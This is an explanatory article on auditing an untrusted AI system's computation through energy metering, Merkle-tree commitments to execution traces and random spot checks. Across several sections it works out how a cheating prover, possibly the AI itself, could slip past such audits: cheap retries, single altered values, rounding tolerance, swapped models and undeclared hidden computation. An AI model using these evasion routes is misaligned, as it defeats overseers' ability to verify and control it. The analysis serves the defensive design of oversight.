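# Auditing an untrusted AI's computation with energy limits and cryptographic execution traces

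## The proposal and the three questions an audit must answer

Auditing a computation means finding out what a computer calculated without having to trust whoever controls it. This is a problem when one party owns the machines and another has a stake in the result. A customer who rents servers wants to know that the provider ran the job rather than returning a plausible guess. A regulator may want to know that a company trained only the AI models it declared. Even when the operator is honest, the AI system on its machines may not be, so an audit can't rely on the system's account of its own work.

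Computer scientists call the party being audited the prover and the auditor the verifier. Here the prover is an AI system or the operator of its machines, and the verifier usually has much less computing power. In *State of the Art Report*, a survey of the field, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) require that checking an answer take much less effort than computing it, since otherwise the verifier might as well do the computation itself. They also discuss older methods. The verifier can have several machines do the same job and compare answers, but this assumes that the machines fail independently, and cloud servers tend to share hardware and software. The verifier can also trust a special chip, or a remote machine's report of the software it is running, but then the chip or the report must be protected from attack. The audits described here try to require less trust by using cryptography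 to constrain what the prover can claim and physical limits on energy, time and memory to constrain what it can do.

### The LessWrong proposal

The idea of auditing a dangerous AI this way has come up on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk. Contributors often debated "boxing", which means running a powerful AI on an isolated machine and letting it only answer questions. Sceptics replied that a clever enough system would persuade its keepers to release it. In *Saving the World*, a thread that asked readers what they were doing to improve the world, a self-described Bitcoin core developer answered that the sceptics had the wrong setup in mind. The developer argued that an "unfriendly" AI, the forum's term for one whose aims conflict with human welfare, still performs computation, which "is energetically bounded and can be audited". The developer added that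 anyone who lets such a system do unaudited computation has already failed.

The developer was building a virtual machine for this purpose, a program that imitates a simple computer and runs other programs inside it. Its interpreter would have at most 1,000 lines of MISRA C, a restricted form of C for safety-critical software, so that engineers could prove its security properties with existing tools. Ordinary virtual machines are too complicated for that, and people routinely find bugs in them that let a program break out. The new machine would also enforce strict typing, under which every piece of data has a declared kind that limits what a program may do with it. The developer regarded typing as one layer of the defence, and mostly as a help in designing the AI itself. The machine's language would be "total", meaning that every program in it eventually halts. A total language cannot express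 every computation, but it avoids the problem that no general method can predict whether a program will stop.

On how to record the computation, another commenter pointed to work on succinct proofs (SNARKs), which are short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. The developer knew of this work but thought its cryptography was much too slow and a poor fit for programs that modify themselves. The developer proposed "something much simpler", which was to take one-way hashes of the result and then prune the tree of executed steps down to a small part that the AI must reveal. The aim was to make cheating need more running time than the AI had. The auditors could compare that running time with the energy consumed.

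A commenter on *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, a late December 2014 post for a reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, described a version of the same scheme that limits the AI's energy. The AI receives a question and an energy budget in megajoules, answers, and halts. An ammeter attached to a circuit breaker enforces the budget. The auditors then demand part of the AI's call graph, the record of which routine invoked which, and the AI cannot know beforehand which part they will choose. One reader asked what would stop the AI from pretending that a hard question had exhausted its resources. The commenter replied that the AI must hand over a trace whether or not it finds an answer, and that if the trace fails validation, the operators terminate the system and never run it again. The same reader asked whether deception becomes harder to spot among legitimate steps as tasks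 grow more complex, and the commenter conceded that this was an open question.

A thought experiment from these discussions shows the principle in a crude form. An AI runs in a room with metered electricity, and the room is rigged to blow up unless the AI delivers proof of work matching the energy it consumes. A proof of work is an answer that is easy to check and that, as far as anyone knows, takes a predictable amount of computation to find. The AI can therefore spend its energy only on solving useless puzzles. The actual proposal replaces the puzzles with useful work and uses the record to estimate how much computation that work required.

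The proposal's boldest claim is that cryptography makes it impossible to fake a trace "without doing an energetically detectable multiple of the purported work". The exchange doesn't state how large that multiple is, and it includes no specification or proof. A reader in *Saving the World* asked where to find the theory written up, but the thread contains no reference. The claim therefore needs to be tested against research that other people did for other reasons, some of it much older than the thread.

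### A small machine that checks large ones

In 1991 the computer scientists László Babai, Lance Fortnow, Leonid Levin and Mario Szegedy published *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*. Software and hardware were growing too complicated to trust, so they wanted to concentrate all the trust in one tiny checker. They wrote that their method would let a single reliable personal computer supervise a herd of supercomputers running powerful but unreliable software on untested hardware. That closely matches the aim of the LessWrong proposal, which came about two decades later.

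One wrong addition among a million can make the final answer wrong, and a checker who reads twenty randomly chosen lines of the computation's record will almost certainly miss it. Babai and his co-authors showed how to rewrite the record in a redundant form, so that a false claim leaves inconsistencies nearly everywhere and a few random probes will probably find one. The checker's running time then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. If it grew as the cube, for example, a billion-step computation would take a little over three times as long to check as a million-step one, because the base-2 logarithm rises only from about 20 to about 30. The method also needs the input in an error-correcting code, since a checker that reads so little would otherwise overlook a small change to the input.

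Work published in 1992 led to a still stronger result, the probabilistically checkable proof theorem. Woodcock and colleagues explain that the proof of any valid mathematical assertion can be encoded so that a verifier can check it by inspecting only a constant number of places, however long the proof is. The prover has to do the extra work of producing the encoding. Early implementations were very slow, and even after improvements of several orders of magnitude, Woodcock and colleagues still judged in 2022 that the prover's overhead limited these systems to smaller computations. The LessWrong scheme avoids that work by sampling the record in its ordinary form, but it can therefore miss a single well-placed error.

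### What the prover records, and how it commits to the record

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI systems, is largely a sequence of matrix multiplications. A matrix is a grid of numbers, called weights. Multiplying a list of numbers by a matrix produces a new list, in which each number is a weighted sum of the old ones. Between multiplications, the network applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Training is the process that sets the weights.

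Take a toy network that decides on loans. It receives two numbers, an applicant's income and debt. The first matrix has the rows (2, 1) and (1, −1), so an income of 1 and a debt of 2 become 2×1 + 1×2 = 4 and 1×1 − 1×2 = −1. The fixed rule turns the −1 into 0. The second matrix has the rows (1, 3) and (2, −1) and produces two scores, one for approval and one for refusal, of which the higher wins. The execution trace is the record of the values the computation passes through on the way from input to output. For two applicants it has eight entries:

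| Entry | What it records | First applicant | Entry | Second applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income and debt | (1, 2) | 5 | (3, 1) |
| 2 | After the first matrix | (4, −1) | 6 | (7, 2) |
| 3 | After removing negatives | (4, 0) | 7 | (7, 2) |
| 4 | Approval and refusal scores | (4, 8): refuse | 8 | (13, 12): approve |

To check one step, a verifier needs the matrix and the entries before and after that step. For instance, anyone with the matrix and entry 5 can work out that entry 6 should be (7, 2). But a prover who knows which step the verifier will check can get that one right and invent the others. The prover must therefore commit to the whole trace before learning which step will be checked.

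The prover can fix its data using a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. The same data always give the same string, and the slightest change gives a completely different one. Some inputs must share a hash, because there are more possible inputs than outputs, but with a good hash function nobody can find such a pair in practice. Woodcock and colleagues call this property collision resistance. For an ideal 256-bit hash, finding a pair by brute force takes around 2^128 attempts. So if the prover hands over the hash of a file today and the file itself tomorrow, the verifier can hash the file and compare the two hashes to see whether it has changed. A short value that fixes data in this way is called a commitment.

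A single hash of the whole trace would oblige the prover to send the whole trace whenever the verifier wanted to see one entry. A Merkle tree, which takes its name from the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, removes that burden. The prover hashes each entry, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and carries on until one value remains. With H for the hash function and h1 to h8 for the hashes of the eight entries, the tree looks like this:

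```
                  root = H(h1234, h5678)
                 /                      \
     h1234 = H(h12, h34)        h5678 = H(h56, h78)
        /          \               /          \
      h12          h34           h56          h78
     /   \        /   \         /   \        /   \
    h1   h2      h3   h4       h5   h6      h7   h8
```

The prover first sends only the root. If the verifier then asks for entry 6, the prover sends the entry, (7, 2), and the hashes h5, h78 and h1234. The verifier hashes the entry to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, combines that with h78 to get h5678, and combines that with h1234. If the result equals the root, the prover committed to (7, 2) as entry 6. To substitute a different entry, the prover would have to find a hash collision somewhere along that path. Each doubling of the trace adds one hash to the answer, so a trace of about a million entries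 needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with a 256-bit hash.

Committing to the Merkle root prevents the prover from changing trace entries after the verifier has chosen which ones to check. It doesn't show that the trace is correct, because the prover can build a valid Merkle tree over eight made-up entries.

### From operations to joules

The other half of the proposal concerns the amount of computation. If each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation, multiplying a list of *n* numbers by an *n* × *n* matrix takes *n*² multiplications and nearly as many additions, or about 2*n*² operations. When *n* is 10,000, that is about 200 million operations. If the prover multiplies in the standard way, the count depends only on the sizes of the matrices, so a verifier who knows a network's layout can calculate how much arithmetic the declared work requires without performing any of it.

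The verifier can make a second estimate of the computation from the outside, by measuring energy use. A watt is one joule per second, so a chip that draws 700 watts while performing 10^15 operations per second uses 0.7 trillionths of a joule per operation. At that rate, a million joules, a little over a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, is enough for about 1.4 × 10^18 operations. If the declared work accounts for only half of that, the verifier has reason to question the declaration. However, the estimate depends on the assumed energy per operation, and it will be too low if the prover's chips are more efficient than the verifier assumes.

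### Three questions

A trace that passes every check does not show that the machine is under control. In the loan example, the verifier could recalculate all eight entries, find that every number and the root match, and still not know whether the machine is under control.

*Did the declared work run?* Yes, somebody computed the entries, because they are the ones that the declared network yields on those inputs. The small reservation is that the computation could have happened earlier or on another machine.

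*Did anything else run?* The verifier cannot tell from the trace. The two loan decisions took 24 operations, and the chip described above could perform about forty trillion times as many in one second. It could have spent the rest of that second running another program, and the eight entries and their root would have been the same. Hidden computation is computation that the prover performs on the audited machines and does not declare. Checking the declared trace cannot reveal it, which is why the LessWrong proposal needed an energy meter and why the tiny virtual machine is there. If the AI can compute only through an interpreter that records each step, the record is complete, but only as long as nothing escapes from the interpreter.

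*What does the declared work amount to?* Algebra shows that, for positive incomes and debts, this network approves an applicant exactly when income is more than two and a half times debt. Checking that the entries match would not reveal that rule. It also would not show whether two and a half is a sensible threshold, whether the bank told its customers about it, or whether the second applicant's income really was 3. A patient reader can work out the rule by hand from eight weights, but nobody can do that with billions. Woodcock and colleagues likewise distinguish verified computation, which takes the program as given and checks whether the execution was consistent with it, from program verification, which compares the program with a specification of what it ought to do.

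One sceptic in *Saving the World* accepted that an audit could all but guarantee that a system was performing a particular computational process, but saw a difficulty in knowing which processes anyone should want a superintelligent system to carry out. The developer argued that finding an answer that looks innocent but secretly serves another aim takes vastly more searching than finding an honest one (2^60 operations against 2^40, in the example given), so energy use would reveal the attempt. The meter would then provide evidence about the system's purposes as well as the quantity of computation. A further worry for this argument, raised in the same thread, is that people may be unable to understand the workings of a system much smarter than they are.

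Separating these questions changes how to read the claim about the energy needed to fake a trace. A prover that skips the declared work and commits to invented entries uses less energy than an honest one, at least on the first attempt. Faking takes a multiple of the honest energy only if the checks force the prover to keep trying until a fake passes. A prover with something to hide also doesn't need to fake anything. It can do the declared work honestly, commit to a true trace, and pass every check while running the hidden computation alongside, using extra energy only for that computation.

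## Fixing the trace in advance and checking random parts of it

Before the computation starts, the prover and the verifier agree on the program, the network's weights and the input. The verifier doesn't need a copy of the weights, which can take up many gigabytes. A Merkle root of them is enough, because the prover can later open individual weights against that root just as it opens entries of the trace. The two sides also settle which entries feed into which, so that the prover can't afterwards claim that a suspicious number came from somewhere convenient. The audit then runs like this:

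1. The prover runs the program, records the trace, and sends the verifier the answer and the trace's Merkle root.
2. The verifier draws random positions in the trace.
3. For each position, the prover opens the entry, the entries that feed into it, and the weights that the step uses.
4. The verifier checks every opened value against the two roots.
5. The verifier recalculates each chosen step from its inputs and compares the result with the recorded entry.
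6. The verifier confirms that the trace begins with the agreed input and ends with the answer that the prover gave.

The positions have to come from a source that the prover can neither predict nor influence, which rules out a random-number generator on the audited machine. The verifier performs the last check every time, because otherwise the prover could commit to an honest trace and report a different answer.

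Suppose the prover in the loan example wants to approve the first applicant, whom the network refuses. It changes entry 3 from (4, 0) to (4, 4) and then calculates entry 4 correctly from the changed value. The scores come out as (16, 4), an approval. The input is right, the final entry matches the reported answer, and only one of the six steps in the trace is false, the step from entry 2 to entry 3. A verifier who checks one step at random misses it five times out of six.

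Researchers combined random sampling with Merkle trees in this way as early as 2004 for grid computing, in which an organiser splits a big job among many strangers' machines. Each participant receives a list of inputs and has to calculate the same function for each, so a dishonest one may calculate some results and guess the rest. A wrong result doesn't affect the others, and the organiser can often tolerate a few. In a neural network, however, a wrong value affects everything that comes after it, as the loan example shows.

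### What to record, and how finely

Storing a full trace takes a lot of space. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of audit on Llama-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion weights. Their prover committed to 192 tables of intermediate values, each with 64 rows of 4,096 numbers. The tables hold about 50 million numbers, which take up about 200 megabytes at four bytes each. If each row belongs to one token (a word or piece of a word), the trace takes about 3 megabytes per token. A service that produced a billion tokens a day would fill about 3 petabytes a day.

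A prover could record far more than that. A model with seven billion weights performs roughly 14 billion multiplications and additions per token, and recording every result would take 56 gigabytes. The prover could also record only the input and the output, but then the verifier would have to repeat the whole computation to check anything.

Recording the trace in finer steps doesn't improve the chance of catching a single false operation for the same amount of checking work. Suppose that the trace has *s* steps that each take the same amount of work, and one of them is false. A verifier who checks *k* different steps at random finds the false one with probability *k*/*s* and redoes *k*/*s* of the work. Splitting every step into ten reduces the work per check to a tenth, but the false operation is now in one of ten times as many steps. The chance of catching it is always the share of the work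 that the verifier repeats, so a verifier who wants to be 99% sure has to repeat 99% of the computation. Finer recording is still convenient, because the prover has less to send for each check and the verifier needs less memory.

The prover doesn't have to keep the whole trace. It can build the Merkle tree during the computation, save the state at intervals, and regenerate the steps in between when the verifier asks for them. In a million-step computation with a saved state every 100 steps, the prover keeps 10,000 states. To answer 459 queries, it re-runs at most 45,900 steps, under 5% of the computation. This works only if the second run reproduces the first exactly, which rounding differences between machines can prevent.

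### The chance of missing a false step

Let *f* be the fraction of steps in the trace that are false. A randomly drawn step is correct with probability 1 − *f*. If the verifier makes *k* independent draws, the chance that all of them land on correct steps, so that the cheat goes unnoticed, is

(1 − *f*)^*k*

TIG Foundation's *Probabilistic Verification* describes a network that uses the formula in practice. Participants submit batches of computed solutions and must then provide Merkle proofs for a random few. If half of a batch is fake, three random samples have a 1/8 chance of missing every fake, so they expose the fraud 87.5% of the time.

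The length of the trace doesn't appear in the formula. If 1% of the steps are false, 459 checks find one with 99% probability, whether the trace has a million steps or a trillion. For small *f*, the number of checks that gives 99% detection is about 4.6 divided by *f*:

| Share of steps that are false | Checks for 99% detection | Chance that 459 checks find a false step |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | almost 100% |
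| 10% | 44 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 459 | 99% |
| 0.1% | about 4,600 | 37% |
| One in a million | about 4.6 million | 0.05% |

The last row assumes the verifier may draw the same step more than once. If the trace has exactly a million steps and the verifier never repeats a draw, 990,000 checks are enough, which is again 99% of the work.

So a few hundred checks will catch a prover who skipped a noticeable part of the job, but they will almost never catch one who did the job and changed a single value. Checking repeated runs helps somewhat. If a prover changes one step in a million in every run and faces 459 checks each time, a check will find a false step after about 2,200 runs on average. That may be soon enough to catch a company that routinely cheats its customers, but it doesn't protect against a system that needs only one false answer to get through.

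### What a fake costs

The same formula can be used to test the LessWrong developer's claim that faking a trace takes a detectable multiple of the energy of an honest run. Whether the claim holds depends on what happens after a fake fails.

A prover that invents half of the trace saves about half of the energy but passes 459 checks with probability 2^−459. If one failed check ends the system for good, as in the *Superintelligence* reading group's scheme, the near-certainty of failing stops the prover, and the energy meter plays no part.

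Suppose instead that the verifier allows another attempt but sets a new input each time, so that the prover can't reuse earlier work. Let *W* be the work that an honest run takes. Each attempt takes (1 − *f*)*W*, and the prover needs (1 − *f*)^−*k* attempts on average before one passes, so the expected total is *W*(1 − *f*)^(1−*k*). With *f* at 1% and 459 checks, that is about 100 times the honest work, which is certainly detectable. TIG Foundation relies on the same effect: a participant caught submitting fakes has wasted the genuine work in the batch. However, the verifier would hardly need to measure energy after rejecting about a hundred submissions, because the rejections would already reveal the cheating.

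The problem is harder when no verifier is present to draw the positions. The prover can then feed the Merkle root into a hash function and read the positions off the output. It can't choose a trace that leads to convenient positions, because any change to the trace changes the root and scrambles the output. Anyone can check the result later without talking to the prover. But if a position falls on an invented entry, the prover can now privately change that entry and try again with the new root and positions. It still needs (1 − *f*)^−*k* attempts on average, but each one takes little computation, since the prover keeps all of its genuine work and only recalculates some hashes.

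Let *c* be the cost of one such retry. Cheating saves work as long as (1 − *f*)^−*k* × *c* is smaller than *fW*, the work that the prover skipped. Take a job with a million steps, each of which multiplies a list by a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix. At 200 million operations per step, an honest run takes 2 × 10^14 operations. Assume, generously to the verifier, that a retry takes 1,000 hashes at 5,000 operations each, or 5 million operations. With 459 checks the comparison looks like this:

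| Share of steps skipped | Expected attempts | Cost of the attempts (operations) | Work saved (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 101 | 5 × 10^8 | 2 × 10^12 |
| 3% | 1.2 million | 6 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^12 |
| 5% | 17 billion | 8 × 10^16 | 10^13 |
| 10% | 10^21 | 5 × 10^27 | 2 × 10^13 |

A prover that skips 5% of the steps has to use about 400 times the energy of the whole honest job to get its fake accepted, which is the multiple stated in the claim. At 3%, the retries use about as much energy as the skipped steps would have, so the energy meter reads the same as it would for an honest run. At 1%, the retries use a four-thousandth of the energy saved, so faking takes less energy than doing the job honestly and is still almost certain to succeed eventually.

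Under the same assumptions, raising the number of checks to about 1,300 makes skipping 1% of the computation unprofitable, and raising it to about 10,600 does the same for 0.1%. The audit's designers can also deliberately slow the function that turns the root into positions. This slows a cheat more than an honest prover, because the cheat has to run the function on every attempt and the honest prover runs it only once.

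None of this helps against a single false step in a million. The prover then needs 1.0005 attempts on average, so it nearly always succeeds the first time. It does all but a millionth of the declared work and uses almost exactly as much energy as an honest run. The claim therefore holds for a prover that skips a substantial part of the job, if a failed attempt destroys its genuine work or if there are enough checks that retrying uses more energy than it saves. It fails for small omissions when retries take little energy, and for a prover that is willing to do the full amount of work to produce a different answer.

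Earlier research on cheating mostly dealt with people who want to avoid work. In *Uncheatable Distributed Computations*, Golle and Mironov (2001) considered participants who are paid for lending their computers and so have a reason to claim credit for work they didn't do. For example, participants might search for the input that gives a particular output from a one-way function. Only one participant's share of the search contains the right input, so any of the others could skip the search and report that they found nothing, without being caught. To prevent this, the organiser secretly picks a few inputs from each share, calculates their outputs, and adds these "ringers" to the outputs that the participant must look for. Someone who skips a tenth of the search has a one in ten chance of missing each ringer. The chance of escaping is again (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *k* is now the number of ringers.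 The scheme needs no trace or Merkle tree, but it only works for jobs in which the organiser can plant answers.

Golle and Stubblebine's *Distributed Computing with Payout* explicitly assumes that participants want money, which makes even weak checks effective. Someone who gains a dollar by cheating and forfeits a thousand when caught loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 0.1%. The same reasoning may well apply to a cloud provider with a reputation to protect. But an AI system that cares about one particular answer has no comparable reason to be deterred by a 0.05% risk of being caught.

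### Checking paths through a neural network

Anchuri and colleagues adapted commit-then-sample to neural networks for cases where a customer pays for one model but may be getting another. The provider might substitute a cheaper model, or one without safety training because it refuses fewer requests. A public Merkle root commits to the advertised model's weights, and for each query the provider commits to the values of all the network's neurons. A layer is one matrix multiplication with its fixed rule, and a neuron is one number in the resulting list.

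Anchuri and colleagues found that recalculating a randomly chosen neuron from the neurons that feed into it is a weak test, because related models tend to behave alike in their early layers and diverge only later. If the provider runs a substitute model and commits to its trace, most early neurons will match what the advertised weights would produce, and a random check is likely to land on one of them.

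Their protocol instead checks neurons along a path. The verifier recalculates a random output neuron, then one of the neurons that fed into it, and so on back to the input. In the loan example, the verifier might first check that the second applicant's approval score is 1×7 + 3×2 = 13, then that the income of 3 and the debt of 1 produce the 2 in that sum. Every path passes through the late layers, where substitutes are detectable, and ends at the input, which the prover can't alter. Much of the improvement probably comes from spreading the checks evenly, one per layer.

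#### The assumption behind the test

The method relies on a property that Anchuri and colleagues call trace separation. If two models run on the same query and their outputs differ by at least δ_out, their traces also differ by at least δ_trace, except with a small probability ε_sep. If the path test also fails to detect a trace that far from the true one with probability at most ε_tst, then a substitute model whose output differs by at least δ_out escapes detection with probability at most ε_sep + ε_tst. The proof is short. It is harder to show that real models have trace separation, since there is no theorem for this and the evidence has to come from experiments.

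In one experiment, the researchers trained one copy of ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million weights, to tell dogs from cats and another to tell dogs from squirrels. They ran both on 3,522 pictures of dogs and followed 50 random paths for each picture. On each path they measured how far the second model's values would shift the results of the first model's layers. The two copies hardly differed in the first layer, but no path had an average difference below 0.070. The result held when both copies were trained to tell dogs from cats using different dog pictures, with a smallest difference of 0.081.

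For language models, they compared Llama-2-7B with the version its developers fine-tuned for chat. The two models' weights differ by only about 5% on average. Across 25 text sequences, the mean difference grew from 0.013 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.267 in the last. Anchuri and colleagues report that the path test never failed when the models behaved very differently.

They also tried to forge traces. In the main attempt, the forger used numerical optimisation to look for internal values that fitted the advertised model's weights. Over about 3.5 million paths, the closest forgery differed from the true trace by 0.373. In another attempt, the forger took the genuine model's output, swapped the scores of its most and least likely tokens, and adjusted the internal values to match. The smallest difference was then 0.031. In a third attempt, on a toy network, the forger worked backwards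 from the output. No forgery got within 0.0001 of the true values in every layer, but 73% got within 0.1. Whether a forgery passes therefore depends heavily on the verifier's tolerance, which can't be zero because machines round differently.

The problem with using these distances as evidence about forgers is that they measure how far the forged values are from the true ones, which the verifier never sees. The verifier can only check whether each opened value follows from the ones before it. In the forged loan decision, the final scores are (16, 4), far from the true (4, 8), but only one step fails its check. A large distance shows that the trace is wrong somewhere, but it doesn't show that a random path is likely to pass through the error.

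#### What the path test guarantees

Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that if a prover alters one neuron in a layer of *N* and calculates everything after it correctly, a random path hits that neuron with probability 1/*N*. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, that is about 0.02%. Raising the probability to 99% would take about 18,900 independent paths, which together would visit about 99% of the layer's neurons, so the verifier would have to repeat nearly the whole computation.

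The authors therefore offer a narrower guarantee. The test detects a provider that runs a different model and submits that model's real trace, as long as the two models' outputs differ enough. The forgery experiments suggest some resistance to traces the provider fabricates, but the authors leave protection against arbitrary cheating in language models as an open problem. They argue that for classifiers with only two possible answers, the guarantee extends to any cheating, because the provider can only flip the answer. That argument seems hasty, because having only two answers limits what the provider can claim but not how it forges the trace, and changing one neuron might be enough to flip the answer.

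The guarantee also doesn't cover a substitute whose outputs stay close to the original's. This matters to an auditor who wants to know how much computing capacity the declared work used, even though a customer might accept the nearly identical answers. A compressed copy of the model leaves part of the machine free for something else.

The protocol gives a weaker guarantee but is very fast. On a machine with a single consumer graphics card, committing to the trace of Llama-2-7B took 5.8 milliseconds, and opening one entry took 0.007 milliseconds. On the same machine, zkLLM, a system that produces succinct proofs for language models, took 388 seconds per query, about 67,000 times as long as the commitment. Verification took 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for zkLLM. The protocol's proofs are larger, at about 3.4 megabytes compared with 183 kilobytes, because the prover has to send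 the weights along each path as well as the neurons' values. The verifier therefore sees parts of the model, which a company may not want to reveal.

When the commitment itself selects the path, this speed also lets a cheating prover retry quickly. If its fake passes on most random paths, the prover will seldom need more than one or two attempts. Anchuri and colleagues warn that their protocol needs care before anyone uses it without a live verifier, and they list a secure version for that setting as an open problem. They also describe a variant with two competing servers, which replaces random sampling with a search for the point where the servers disagree.

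### Sampling without a Merkle tree

*Statistical Proof of Execution (SPEX)* (Dallachiesa, Pitasi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the sampling but replaces the Merkle tree with a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at zero. To add an item, the prover hashes it to several places in the row and sets those bits to one. To look up an item, the verifier checks whether all of its bits are set. The filter never misses an item the prover added, but it occasionally reports one the prover didn't. It takes up less space than a tree, and a lookup needs no chain of hashes.

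The running example is a sum of prime numbers. The prover receives a list of positions in the sequence of primes, finds the prime at each position, adds it to the filter, and returns the filter with the total. The verifier picks some of the positions at random, finds those primes itself, and looks them up in the filter. If the prover skipped 1% of the primes and the filter gives false positives 1% of the time, a 99% chance of detection takes 463 checks, only four more than without false positives. A dishonest prover could set every bit to one so that each lookup succeeds. To detect this, the verifier also looks up random values that should not be in the filter and counts how many test positive.

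Dallachiesa and colleagues write that faking a proof under sampling schemes like theirs takes at least as much effort as computing the right answer. This milder form of the LessWrong claim is about "lazy" provers, who cut corners to save effort. They treat "adversarial" provers separately, since these may put in more effort than an honest run takes in order to change the result. An adversarial prover can find every prime, build a correct filter, and report the wrong total. The filter shows which values the prover reached, but it doesn't tie them to the answer the way the last step of the Merkle procedure does.

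The verifier guards against such a prover by repeating the entire task with some probability δ and comparing the answers. This method is simple, but a verifier who wants a 50% chance of catching any one false answer must do, on average, half as much computing as the prover.

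## Re-running the sampled steps

Recalculating a sampled step is easy in the loan example, because the numbers are small and whole. But on the chips that run AI models, two honest runs of the same program on the same input often produce slightly different numbers, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the prover cheated. The verifier needs a way to compare results that allows for these differences but still catches cheating.

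### Why honest runs differ

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation. The computer stores a limited number of significant digits, called the mantissa, and an exponent that sets the scale. Many language models use bf16, a 16-bit format so coarse that between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers.

Two chips can follow the rules of the same number format and still get different sums for 256, 1 and −256 if they add the numbers in different orders. If the format can't represent 257 exactly, a chip that adds 256 and 1 first rounds the result to 256 under the usual rule, and adding −256 then gives 0. A chip that adds 256 and −256 first gets 0, and adding 1 then gives 1. Chips usually keep running totals in a more precise format, which makes the differences smaller but doesn't remove them.

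To calculate one neuron's output, a graphics processor (GPU) adds up thousands of products. It splits them among many units that work at the same time, then combines the partial sums. The way it splits them varies. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains that the size of the batch can change the order of addition. The type of chip and the software version can change it too. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, a token may even go to a different sub-network when the batch is crowded.

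These small differences can grow when a model writes text, because each token influences the ones after it. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one scores higher, and the texts then diverge. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test by Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab, in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different answers. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites measurements across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens on essentially every problem. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated runs on a GPU differed from the first run, even with the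 same model and input.

A verifier who regenerated whole answers and compared them would therefore reject many honest provers. Comparing hashes would be worse, since a change in the last digit of one number changes the hash completely. Starting each check from the prover's recorded values limits the differences to those that arise within the checked step. For text, the verifier can feed the prover's own tokens into the model and compute its prediction for the next token at each position. The verifier can handle the remaining discrepancy by making the arithmetic reproducible, having the prover record how it rounded, or accepting small differences.

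### Making the arithmetic reproducible

If every honest run gives identical bits, the verifier only has to check that the outputs are equal. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that settles disputes this way, by having independent machines repeat the computation and compare outputs. The service has to eliminate every source of variation between honest runs, because a difference of even one bit would look like fraud.

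Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab wrote GPU routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. These routines slow matrix multiplication by about 20%, and their results still depend on the type of chip. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running language models, have adopted the approach. *LLM-42* instead proposes that the server generate tokens at full speed, then replay them in groups of a fixed shape so the additions always happen in the same order. If the replay produces a different token, the server goes back and corrects it. This method also works only within one chip architecture. The more recent *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* describes routines for the heaviest operations that give identical bits on different architectures.

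Besides varying the batch size, a server may split a long prompt into pieces or reuse work that it stored for an earlier prompt with the same beginning. *Vosti* (2026) reports that changing such settings produced mismatches in production software. It defines the system as a whole as deterministic if every run with the same model, configuration, prompt and random-number generator state gives exactly the same scores at each position.

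Another solution is to use whole numbers, which computers add exactly in any order. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends converting a model's weights to integers, which many companies already do to save memory and time. It warns that overflow can make the result depend on the order again. Suppose a chip stores numbers from −128 to 127 and replaces anything larger with 127. Then 127 + 50 − 50 gives 77 if the chip adds from left to right, but 127 if it cancels the fifties first. If the chip wraps round to the bottom of the range instead, both orders give 127.

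Baker and colleagues also say the two sides should share random seeds, keep batches together and agree on how to round after division. The verifier can repeat a step to rule out hardware faults, which are rare. They conclude that it is feasible to replicate a model's outputs exactly. Training is harder to reproduce on GPUs with little overhead, although Google DeepMind used fully deterministic infrastructure to train its first Gemini model on Google's own chips.

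With exact arithmetic, the verifier can detect even the smallest change in a step it checks. But the prover has to restrict its hardware and software and may run more slowly, and the verifier needs machines that reproduce the same bits.

### Recording how values were rounded

The prover can also keep its usual order of addition and record the few rounding decisions that might differ for the verifier. Both do the arithmetic in a more precise format than the trace uses, then round each result to the trace's format. They almost always get the same number, and can differ only when the precise result is very close to the midpoint between two neighbouring numbers in the trace's format. In those cases, the prover records which way it rounded. The verifier follows that record if its own precise result is also close to the midpoint, and otherwise uses its own rounding.

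If changing the order of addition moves a precise result by at most a thousandth of the gap between neighbouring numbers, about one value in 500 is close enough to a midpoint to need a recorded decision. The trace of Llama-2-7B that Anchuri and colleagues committed to contains about 50 million numbers, so the prover would record about 100,000 decisions. Their positions and directions would take up about 340 kilobytes, compared with 200 megabytes for the trace.

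The main drawback is that AI chips are slower at the more precise arithmetic. A dishonest prover can also choose how to round those 100,000 values, but each choice is between two numbers that are almost equally close to the precise result. The verifier then continues from exactly the same numbers as the prover, so rounding differences don't build up from one step to the next.

### Accepting small differences

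The prover does the least work if it runs its usual software and the verifier accepts any result that is close enough. A dishonest prover could exploit this tolerance, as the loan network shows. Suppose the verifier accepts any number within 1 of its own result. For the second applicant, the honest entry after the first matrix is (7, 2), and the final scores are 13 for approval and 12 for refusal. The prover records (8, 1) instead and calculates everything else exactly. The second matrix now gives 8 + 3 = 11 for approval and 16 − 1 = 15 for refusal, so the network rejects an applicant it should have approved. A verifier who checks all six steps finds every number within the tolerance.

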